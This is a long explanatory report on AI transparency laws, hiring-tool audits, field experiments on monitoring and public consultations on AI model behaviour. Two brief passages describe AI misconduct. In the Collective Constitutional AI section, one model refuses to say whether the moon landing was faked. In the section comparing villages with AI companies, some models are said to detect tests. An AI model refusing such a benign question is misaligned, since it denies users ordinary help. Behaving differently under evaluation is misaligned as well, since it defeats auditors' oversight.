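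In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company can have mixed motives for such a request. In *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability*, Meehan (2023) warned that disclosure rules often favour large firms because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. This is less of a worry with SB 53, because its heaviest duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue.

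### New York City's law on hiring tools

The state laws on frontier AI are too new to have much of a record, but New York City has been enforcing Local Law 144, on software that screens people for jobs and promotions, since July 2023. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it for racial and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

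The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. In US employment cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

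For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, for the audit reports and notices the law required. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools. Others may have decided that their tools were exempt, because the law applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers assess this themselves. Some may have posted documents that the students could not find, which would still be a problem for applicants. The rest may have ignored the law. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no documents cannot tell whether the employer broke the law.

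The published audits are hard to interpret for the same reason. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have decided the law did not apply to them. Suppose half of all tools have ratios below 0.8, every employer with a good result publishes it, and only one in ten employers with a bad result does. About 91% of the published audits would then show ratios above 0.8.

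In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported on the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection acted mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Some applicants may have had trouble complaining. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, operators failed to direct 75% of the calls to the right place. Applicants also can't easily complain about a tool if nobody has told them that the employer is using one.

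The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. These were not proven violations, but the difference suggests that outright non-compliance explains more of the missing audits than the city had noticed. It also shows that a disclosure law achieves little when the enforcing agency waits for complaints from people who don't know they have anything to complain about.

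### Who the published information is for

Many organizations can comply with a disclosure law and still leave out what affected people need. In 2024, Australia's federal government introduced a policy under which its agencies publish statements on how they use AI. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) collected 101 of these statements. *AI Transparency* (Bano and Zowghi, 2026) examined 92 such statements to see whose needs they served.

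Bano and Zowghi sorted stakeholders by how much risk they face from a system, how much control they have over it and how involved they are with it. They then scored the government's criteria and the agencies' statements against the information each group needs. Most agencies followed the required structure and consistently provided the information most useful to people with a lot of control over the systems, such as those who manage them. The government set fewer criteria for people with high risk and little control, and agencies addressed those criteria less thoroughly.

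The scores cover only the contents of documents, so they don't measure what readers understood or did. But Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check had a similar gap, with no procedure for objecting. The rules are partly at fault. An Australian agency could meet every criterion and still tell a claimant very little, because the criteria require little of the information a claimant needs.

AI companies disclose much less when disclosure is voluntary. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academic researchers led from Stanford, scores major developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company built its model, what the model can do and how people use it. A company gets one point for each item it discloses in enough detail. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies scored an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14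 each.

The fall in the average exaggerates how much individual companies changed, because the researchers also revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies were particularly secretive about their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models after release. SB 53, which took effect the following month, does little about these gaps. A company could meet the law's transparency report requirement without disclosing any of the three, although a separate California law requires documentation of training data. The index does not score safety itself, so a company could score well by openly describing a dangerous model.

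### The case for requiring disclosure

Supporters of SB 53 argue that legislators need information before they can write good rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that regulating too early may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave the public exposed. It recommends letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to check it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly presents SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. The Carnegie report accepts that California still needs stronger evaluation and better information about serious incidents. Two of its contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, companies with an interest in how strict the next laws are.

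SB 53 has already influenced other legislation, but not yet in the way this argument predicts. New York and Illinois borrowed its text, including its narrow definition of an incident, before California had published its first annual summary of incidents, so they could not yet have learned much from the law's results. The strongest pressure to revise SB 53 came from the Hugging Face break-in, which the law had not required anyone to report.

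There is better evidence that courts can use compulsory records. Forensic laboratories in the United States must test DNA software before using it in criminal cases, and the results show the kinds of sample on which it has performed acceptably. Jin and colleagues cite two federal cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, in which judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. The laboratories' records affected these cases because the defendants had a reason to use them and the judges had the authority to act on them.

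Records can also mislead courts. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the judge counted compliance with recognised standards as a reason to admit the software's results. Jin and colleagues found that audits could comply with one of those standards while omitting details that outsiders needed to verify the audits' claims. SB 53 also lets developers omit details, by redacting trade secrets and security information from what they publish. But they must describe and justify each redaction as far as possible and keep the unredacted version for five years, so a court could still order them to produce it.

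Compulsory disclosure has also helped people outside government to investigate. Local Law 144 made a missing audit report significant and gave researchers a legal standard to count against. The Australian policy gave Bano and Zowghi 92 documents to compare on the same criteria. In both cases, the researchers learned much more about whether organisations had complied than about whether any AI system had improved. Meehan argues that disclosure laws often fail without serious enforcement, and proposes a funded agency that commissions independent audits and can impose substantial fines on companies and their leaders.

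The ban on misleading statements is the part of the case with the least evidence. A company that publishes nothing can't be caught lying, so it makes sense to require it to describe its safety practices and to punish false descriptions. But SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and the Attorney General can't sue until someone discovers that a statement was misleading.

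Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 illustrates both difficulties. A court might well find the report's public wording on the speed of AI research reasonable, even though the private version was less definite. An official who read only the public version would have had no reason to question that wording. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will have a legal right to compare the public and private versions of what every large developer publishes under SB 315.

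## Whether information and monitoring change behaviour

Supporters of disclosure laws expect organisations to behave better once outsiders can see what they are doing. For that to happen, five things usually have to be true:

1. The information is accurate.
2. It reaches people who can use it.
3. Those people can act together.
4. The organisation would lose something if they acted.
5. The organisation responds by changing its conduct, and not only what it discloses.

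A hygiene grade in a restaurant window can meet all five conditions. Diners see the grade as they choose where to eat. They don't need to coordinate, because the owner loses money whenever enough of them eat elsewhere. The owner's surest way to get a better grade is to keep the kitchen cleaner.

Suppose a company sells landlords software that scores people who apply to rent a flat, and publishes how often the software is wrong. The figures may anger tenants' groups, but the company's customers are landlords, and a landlord with twenty applicants for one flat may not care if the software wrongly rejects three of them. If the criticism became uncomfortable, the company could switch to a more flattering measure of error without changing the software.

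One weak premise can make the whole argument unlikely to hold. Suppose that four of the five premises each have a 90% chance of being true, but the fifth, that the company is vulnerable to pressure, has only a 10% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five are true is 6.6%. Perfectly accurate information would raise this only to 7.3%, while a 50% chance of vulnerability would raise it to 33%.

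In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied disclosure policies and developed the idea of "targeted transparency". *Social Accountability* (Fox 2015) summarises this as accessible information that people consider useful, can act on, and can fit into their routines. The restaurant grade qualifies, but a long technical report on the scoring software probably would not, however complete it was.

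Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2018 that even full transparency about an algorithm or its data may do little for accountability, as cited in Aula and Erkkilä's *AI and transparency* (2024). One reason is that a fully transparent algorithm can still cause harm through its interaction with particular data in a particular setting. Aula and Erkkilä add that disclosures often lack a "critical audience" with the knowledge and resources to challenge a decision, and that knowing about a harm may be of little use if no law covers the harm.

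Information can also change behaviour without collective action. Managers may change their plans because they expect a protest, or staff may work harder when they feel watched. Field experiments are useful because they measure the total effect of providing information, whichever way it works. The best ones concern village roads and clinics.

### Road building in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared two ways of preventing theft from road projects in 608 villages in Java. In 2003 and 2004, the villages were about to surface dirt roads with government grants, typically of about $8,800. Olken randomly chose some villages to be warned, before construction began, that government auditors would certainly inspect their project. The usual chance of an audit was about 4%.

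Olken also tried to strengthen monitoring by villagers. Officials had to account for their spending at open village meetings, but people in Java consider it rude to attend without a written invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets one. In some villages, Olken's team handed out 300 or 500 invitations to each meeting. In others, it also attached an anonymous comment form to each invitation and read out a summary of the replies at the meeting.

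To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, checked local prices and asked workers what they had earned. They used this to estimate what each road had cost, then compared the estimate with what the village said it had spent. Olken also built four short test roads to measure how much sand and gravel is lost without theft.

In villages without the audit warning, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages with it, a fall of 8.5 percentage points. One version of the analysis, which in effect left out part of the sample, gave a fall of only 4.8 points, which could have been due to chance. When Olken included the walls and drains built along with the roads, the fall was about nine points in every version.

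The invitations raised attendance by about 40% and led to more open discussion of corruption, but neither they nor the comment forms measurably reduced the total amount missing. The invitations did reduce the theft of wages, but materials made up about three-quarters of spending, so the total barely changed. Workers know whether they have been paid and have a strong reason to complain if they haven't, while missing gravel is harder to notice and harms each villager very little. The comment forms reduced theft only when schools distributed them, which stopped village leaders from steering the forms towards their supporters.

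Even the audits had mixed effects on conduct. Project officials in audited villages gave more jobs to their own relatives, a practice the auditors did not check. The officials may have done this as a substitute for stealing, or because they trusted their relatives to do good work.

### Why the audits worked

The auditors in Olken's study promised to read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and Fox argues that officials mainly feared how their neighbours would respond. Fox therefore thinks that many readers misunderstood the audits when they took Olken's results to mean that central audits work and community monitoring does not.

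Olken's data give this some support. Auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimated that missing spending would fall to about 6% in those villages. The threat of an audit also seems to have mattered more than the auditors' corrections, because an extra audit during construction made no significant difference.

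However, the experiment can't show how much the public reading contributed, because Olken promised a reading to every village he warned of an audit. Officials also risked losing future grants and, at least in theory, going to prison. To isolate the effect of the reading, a researcher would have to audit some villages and send the findings only to the government.

The Indonesian government later audited more than 80% of local projects in 70,000 villages. According to Fox, the government's monitoring data do not show whether auditors still read out their findings. Scott Guggenheim, who helped to design the road programme, told Fox that the original effect may have been temporary, because officials later learned that audits rarely led to punishment. The auditors had also been unusually diligent during the experiment, partly because they were finally being paid on time.

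Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the same experiment in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*. They found that the invitations and comment forms substantially reduced missing spending in villages without the audit warning, but that the effect disappeared in villages with the warning. Olken's average had combined the two groups. The reanalysis argues that credible monitoring from above can discourage people from doing their own.

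Fox, by contrast, thinks the audits and the community reinforce each other. Both views could be right, since villagers might leave the investigating to an auditor and still be angry about what the auditor found. But the reanalysis makes it harder to cite Olken as proof that community monitoring is useless.

### Clinics in Uganda

The most encouraging result for community monitoring came from rural Uganda, where Björkman and Svensson (2009), in *Power to the People*, tested a programme in which local organisations held village meetings about the performance of government clinics. Villagers learned how their view of the clinic differed from the staff's, then negotiated a written agreement with the staff on improvements. A year later, child mortality was about a third lower than in comparison villages, and use of outpatient services was 20% higher.

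A follow-up trial tested whether meetings worked without information about staff performance, and Fox reports that the information was crucial. *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials, gives a sample of 75 rural clinics.

About ten years after the first trial, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, tried to reproduce it as closely as possible on a larger scale. They studied 187 health centres in 16 districts and followed 7,288 households. Each community in the programme received a report card comparing its health centre with the district average. Residents met to discuss the results and draw up a plan, with about 100 people at a typical meeting. Staff drew up their own plan, and the two groups then met to agree on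 a joint one. Organisers returned every six months to check on progress.

After 20 months, an index of treatment quality had risen by 0.07 standard deviations and one of patient satisfaction by 0.08. Researchers usually call even an effect of 0.2 small. Health centres in the programme were also 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs, which was the most useful improvement. Raffler and colleagues found no effect on citizens' monitoring of the staff, use of the health centres, child mortality or other health outcomes, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small average effects.

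The staff seem to have improved a little without any extra pressure from citizens. Feeling watched or being compared with other centres may have motivated them. Treatment quality improved nearly twice as much where local government health officials, who unlike patients could discipline staff, attended the meetings. But the officials chose which meetings to attend, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is only suggestive evidence that the power to discipline staff made the difference.

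Raffler and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak results. Citizens could not punish poor service, and staff could plausibly blame the government for shortages of drugs and money. Fewer than one in five households in the programme had heard of the meetings eight months later.

Another possibility is that health in Uganda had improved so much since the first trial that large gains were harder to achieve. The programme did significantly reduce child mortality in areas where children had been dying at the start. In trials in other countries, similar programmes also tend to have larger effects where child mortality was higher. This evidence is suggestive, but Raffler and colleagues examined many subgroups, and some would show an effect by chance.

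The lack of sanctions probably isn't the whole explanation. The first trial had very large effects even though, according to Fox, villagers there also seem to have relied mainly on social pressure.

### Maternal care in Indonesia and Tanzania

Two trials reported in *Can transparency and accountability programs improve health?* (Arkedis, Creighton, Fung and colleagues, 2021) show more clearly where such efforts fail. The trials compared 100 participating communities in Indonesia and 100 in Tanzania with an equal number that did not take part.

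In each participating community, a facilitator met about 15 interested residents and told them how many local women received care during pregnancy, gave birth in a clinic or saw a health worker afterwards. The residents decided what to do about any problems. The facilitator organised six meetings over about three months but, by design, offered no money, technical help or useful contacts.

On average, the programme had no significant effect on the use or quality of care, infants' health or civic participation. Participants did try to bring about change. In 87% of the communities they completed at least one activity, such as encouraging their neighbours to give birth in a clinic, but they achieved what they had set out to do in only about 45%. A year and a half later, participants could name a specific improvement in 35% of communities, and two or more in only 14% of communities in Indonesia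 and 4% in Tanzania.

These percentages come largely from interviews with participants, who may have taken credit for improvements that would have happened anyway. But they suggest that people understood the information and were willing to act on it, and that most of the drop-off came between acting and getting results. In Tanzania, nearly three-quarters of the women surveyed at the start had no choice of health facility, so a patient unhappy with the local clinic could not easily go elsewhere.

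### Voice and teeth

Fox had already proposed an explanation for the mixed results of such programmes, based mainly on his rereading of 25 quantitative evaluations. He distinguishes *tactical* from *strategic* programmes. A tactical programme gives local people information and relies on their voice alone. A strategic programme combines several methods, reduces the risks of speaking up, connects people beyond their own village, and comes with reforms that make the government more responsive. He concludes that tactical programmes have had mixed results, while strategic ones are much more promising.

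In his summary, voice needs "teeth", meaning the state's capacity to respond to what citizens say. The state can respond by punishing officials, but also by changing their incentives or removing opportunities for corruption.

Programmes that rely on people to complain once they know the facts may put those people in danger. Indian media have reported the murders of at least 50 people who had requested information under the country's right-to-information law.

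Some trials of participation failed to increase it. In Uttar Pradesh, India, researchers told parents about their children's poor results and about the village committees that were supposed to oversee schools. 92% of villagers did not know that these committees existed, and local officials chose the parents who sat on them. None of the methods the researchers tried got parents more involved with the public schools. Fox suggests counting this as a false negative, since the trial could not show what real oversight by parents would achieve. He compares weak programmes to too small a dose of a vaccine, which can fail without showing that vaccines don't work.

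Information has been more effective when officials had something to lose. Fox describes an experiment in which poor people in India applied for food ration cards. Officials ignored most of the ordinary applications, but applicants who also filed a request under the right-to-information law consistently got their cards. Only bribery was as effective. Officials who ignore an information request risk a fine and may worry about their chances of promotion.

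The same pattern appears in elections. Raffler and colleagues cite a study by Grossman and Michelitch in which Ugandan politicians performed better after voters received information about their work, but only in competitive constituencies. Competition may help in other settings too. In Pakistani villages with several public and private schools, publishing test scores improved children's later results, according to Arkedis and colleagues.

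Fox's method has serious limits. He sorted the programmes into tactical and strategic after he knew how they had turned out, and he concentrated on studies that were influential among development workers. His comparison also does not rest on trials that randomly assigned places to one approach or the other. A government that agrees to a strategic programme is probably keener to improve services, and might have done so anyway. Fox says that the cases are not proof and that some are more strategic than others.

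His argument is also hard to refute. If a programme fails, someone can always say that it did too little. A fair test would require researchers to classify each programme before seeing its results.

The two later sets of trials come fairly close to such a test. The programme in Indonesia and Tanzania was plainly tactical, because the organisers withheld any outside help, and it had no measurable effect on average, as Fox would have predicted. The Ugandan replication fits his theory less well. He had partly credited the first trial's success to negotiated agreements between villagers and staff, but the replication had such agreements too and achieved very little. The evidence that information alone usually has little effect has therefore become stronger since he wrote, while the claim that strategic programmes work still depends mostly on case studies and comparisons between places that differ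 in many ways.

Even a programme with strong enforcement power may only move the problem elsewhere, which Fox calls "squeezing the balloon". In India and Indonesia, some officials seem to have responded to closer monitoring of wages by inflating bills for materials instead.

### Naming face-analysis companies

The best-known evidence that publicity can change AI products comes from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It tested products from Face++, IBM and Microsoft on photographs of members of parliament from several countries. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, and the audit named the companies. Within seven months, each company had released a new version.

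In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the new versions on the same photographs, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered. The figures are historical and do not measure the accuracy of current products.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
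|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, still had error rates similar to those of the three companies before the audit. This is good evidence that publicity made a difference, particularly because all three named companies improved so quickly.

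This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, though. Nobody tested Amazon's and Kairos's products the first time, so those products may also have been improving, from an even worse start. The auditors also did not choose at random which companies to name.

If an audit reuses the same photographs, a company that knows it failed can tune its product to them, much as officials in Java could keep their accounts in order while hiring relatives. To find out whether the software had improved more generally, an auditor would need photographs that the companies had never seen.

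The companies also had commercial reasons to fix this fault. The product's failures were embarrassing and easy to understand, and a more accurate product would be easier to sell. The audit did not test whether publicity could persuade a company to give up something profitable, such as selling face recognition to the police. For people who objected to that use, a lower error rate might have made things worse by making the software more attractive to buyers.

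Four years later, Raji and Buolamwini (2023), in *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, wrote that it was still difficult to turn independent audits into corporate accountability. Audit tools have not solved this problem. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, discusses Ojewale and colleagues' review of 435 audit tools, which divides an audit into seven stages, from discovering harms to campaigning about the results. Kun points out that none of these stages directly corresponds to a change in the AI system. His own model of accountability makes change a separate final step, because punishing a company for past behaviour does not by itself protect future users of its product.

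### From villages to AI companies

AI companies differ from village clinics in ways that could make publicity more effective. A nurse in Uganda can't produce drugs that the government has failed to deliver, but a developer usually has the staff and money to correct a fault it learns about, and it can release the correction to every customer at once. Journalists, academics and competitors are eager to read about a large company's mistakes, so a disclosure doesn't have to reach most users to have an effect.

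On the other hand, outsiders have a harder time establishing the facts about AI models. Olken's engineers could dig up a road and interpret what they found without the builders' help. An auditor often depends on the developer for access to a model, and some models can now detect tests. Users are also scattered across the world and rarely know one another, while residents of a village share a clinic and can meet to discuss it.

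The largest difference is probably what the organisation stands to lose. Kun gives the example of Wi-Fi equipment makers, which submit their products for compatibility testing because nobody would buy a hotspot that worked with only some devices. Carmakers accept inspections because the law requires them. He argues that neither customers nor the law yet puts enough pressure on AI companies to make their products reliably accountable.

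This pressure also varies within the AI industry. A person who pays for a chatbot can switch to a competitor, much as parents in the Pakistani villages could choose another school. A benefit claimant flagged by a city's model can't take her claim to another city, and a tenant can't choose the landlord's software. People in their position often have the most at stake, but information alone will probably help them least.

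The face-analysis audit and the village trials suggest that publicity works best on faults that are easy to demonstrate, cheap to fix and embarrassing in front of paying customers. This is an extrapolation, but researchers could test it by auditing a large number of hiring tools, publishing the results for a randomly chosen half, and sending the other companies their results privately. Retesting the tools with new data would show whether public naming had any effect beyond that of private notice. If the researchers also recorded which faults were expensive to fix, they could see whether publicity had any effect on those.

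## Public consultations on AI and what they changed

Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked about a thousand people or more how their models should behave, and governments have consulted on AI laws and on particular systems. None of these consultations gave participants a binding vote, so they had an effect only where the company or government chose to act on the answers or was pressured to.

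### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with *Constitutional AI*, in which a model compares possible answers against a set of written principles, called a *constitution*, and learns to give the ones that fit better. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters used in other training methods.

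In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 US adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography. It did not account for race, which the survey company could not track, and it left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

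Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, reasoning that a constitution could not give a model the means to do so. The suggestion looks much more relevant now that some models can send emails.

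To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one would score 0.57. If the larger group contained two-thirds of the participants, about 83% of all participants would support this statement, but it would miss the cut-off of 0.723.

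*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, because a large majority could not outvote the other group. But it protects only minorities that show up as a separate voting group, so a small minority spread across both groups could still lose every vote.

The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

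Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Any consistent difference between the models must therefore come from the principles, which makes the comparison unusually good evidence of influence. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained why it was real, while the other refused to answer. The public model also showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, and did about as well as the other model in maths and language.

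However, the researchers wrote some of their questions to bring out differences between the models, so the moon-landing example doesn't show how often ordinary users would notice a difference. They also had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

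The public model was an experiment, and much less of the public's constitution reached Anthropic's customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024), the company added one principle from this research to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, to encourage respect for disability rights. The public constitution had asked for responses that were accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, so one can trace this idea from the participants to a released product. But Anthropic chose which idea to take, and that idea fitted its existing principles against discrimination.

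In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that mostly explains its reasoning instead of listing separate principles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* calls the document the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that outside experts in fields including law, psychology and philosophy helped to write it. They may well have improved it, but it is hard for an outsider to see how, because an expert's comment on a long essay may have changed the argument of a whole page or nothing at all. A participant could more easily look for her own suggestion in a list of one-line rules.

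### OpenAI's experiments with public input

OpenAI offered grants in May 2023 for experiments in democratic input. It later formed a Collective Alignment team to build the public's views into its products, as OODA Loop reported.

One of the grants paid for a trial described in *OpenAI x DFT*, in which 500 Americans considered divisive questions, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone seeking advice about abortion. Participants compared the values that might guide the chatbot and judged which were wiser in that situation. The organisers combined these judgments into a "moral graph" that a developer could use in training. About 89% of participants considered the final graph fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest. This is a good sign for the procedure, but it does not show whether OpenAI used the graph.

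In another exercise with OpenAI, about 1,000 Americans helped set the agenda for an online discussion, according to a speech published by PDIS, a digital innovation office in Taiwan's government. This gave them some influence over the questions, which participants in most company consultations don't have.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that by February 2025 the company was also running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that the participants were not yet representative but had already influenced some changes to the Spec.

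*Collective alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's next exercise in much more detail. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, and a third of the participants lived in the United States. All of them had to be able to read English. Each person saw five to twenty prompts and ranked four possible answers to each from best to worst. They also explained their choices and could write their own criteria for a good answer. OpenAI selected the prompts and used models to generate the answers. It did not ask participants to read the Spec.

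The company then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with this model about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most often about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. The model may therefore have agreed with people partly because of that training. Also, participants could rank only the answers they were shown, in situations OpenAI had picked.

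OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec and tested which of them brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as a wish for the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

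Staff then decided which proposals to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces three of the outcomes:

| Subject | What participants wanted | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Adopted wording that allows it whatever the topic, politician or party |
| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share wanted OpenAI to allow it | Deferred it for more research and product work |
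| Political content tailored to individuals | Many wanted more of it | Refused, because of the risk of targeting people on a large scale |

The adopted wording made an existing permission clearer, so OpenAI gave up very little. The company says proposals are less likely to succeed when they concern rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. Neither users nor outside software developers can override the highest rules, while a user who dislikes a lower-level default can often ask the chatbot to behave differently. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that users cannot change for themselves.

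OpenAI had a good reason to refuse the request for tailored political content. Participants had judged one answer at a time, without considering what might happen if someone sent individually tailored messages to millions of voters. A binding vote on these rankings would have forced OpenAI to ignore this risk. But the company's own interests can also count against a popular proposal. The Spec that OpenAI (2025) published that October lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of its three goals.

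OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one of several regular reasons for updates. The Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models, and training sometimes fails to produce that behaviour, so new wording may take a while to affect the chatbot or may not work as intended. OpenAI has also released tests that compare its models with the Spec, which could help outsiders check whether a change has taken effect.

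In January 2026, OpenAI published more of the data from the 2025 exercise. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides about 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers to 986 prompts. Participants wrote some of these and rated others that OpenAI supplied. Many of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version of the data keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

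They then tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people, most of whom had taken part before. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the whole group's combined ranking about 75% of the time. They therefore predict the group's preferences reasonably well but any one person's poorly.

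Outsiders could use the data to check on OpenAI by scoring each new model's answers and seeing whether they were getting closer to what participants had wanted. But OpenAI has no obligation to follow those preferences, and Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria represent the participants' views and not the company's.

### Meta's Community Forums

For its 2023 Community Forum on generative AI, Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants answered a survey, discussed the issues in small groups, questioned experts and then answered the survey again.

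In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, participants worked alone and never saw the criteria that others had written. Meta's participants had a better chance to learn from one another and change their minds, but no more authority. The organisers prepared the questions, and Meta decided what to do with the answers. The two surveys can show how discussion changed participants' opinions, but not whether it changed a Meta chatbot.

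### What company staff said about participation

Between September 2022 and January 2023, shortly before these exercises began, researchers at Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI labs and three outside experts about obstacles to public participation. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the labs' occasional attempts at participation gave the public no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the companies.

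One obstacle to participation was the time and money companies had to spend building relationships before they got anything useful. Few staff had experience of working with community groups. It was also unclear who was responsible for participation, and those who took it on got little recognition. Some felt they had to justify the work by its effect on revenue.

Staff also worried about exploiting participants. One recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from them. The same interviewee described how a company might talk to "some Black people" and then treat their approval as proof that it was being fair. Others said companies had little reason to publish their methods, which competitors might copy.

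The last obstacle was that the technology is general-purpose. It is much harder to ask people about a model with thousands of possible uses than to get useful feedback on a particular product. One interviewee had organised a broad public discussion of AI's benefits and harms, but the company did not think it had a useful impact.

The study was small, and most of the 47 people invited did not take part. Those who did were often already interested in public participation. They may have been more critical of their employers than other staff, but they were also more likely to know of any serious projects. Most could give little detail about public participation at their own company.

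Some of these obstacles have since become smaller. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their methods and much of their data, so fear of competitors no longer seems to keep them from publishing. OpenAI set up a team for the work and uses models to process responses, which should make it easier to consult more people. Both companies also found ways to ask the public about a general-purpose model, Anthropic by asking for broad principles and OpenAI by asking about specific conversations.

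The public still lacks decision-making power. Mushkani and colleagues describe a tier of participation in which a company feeds limited public input into a process it owns, and all the company consultations fit that tier. Anthropic's use of experts for its 2026 constitution is also consistent with Groves and colleagues' finding that companies consulted specialists more often than members of the public.

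*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project in Montreal that let participants define more of the task. Thirty community organisations worked for two years on a dataset for training an image generator to depict inclusive public spaces. They contributed 634 concepts, which the project condensed into six criteria. Participants used these criteria to make 37,710 comparisons between images, and Mushkani then fine-tuned the generator on their preferences.

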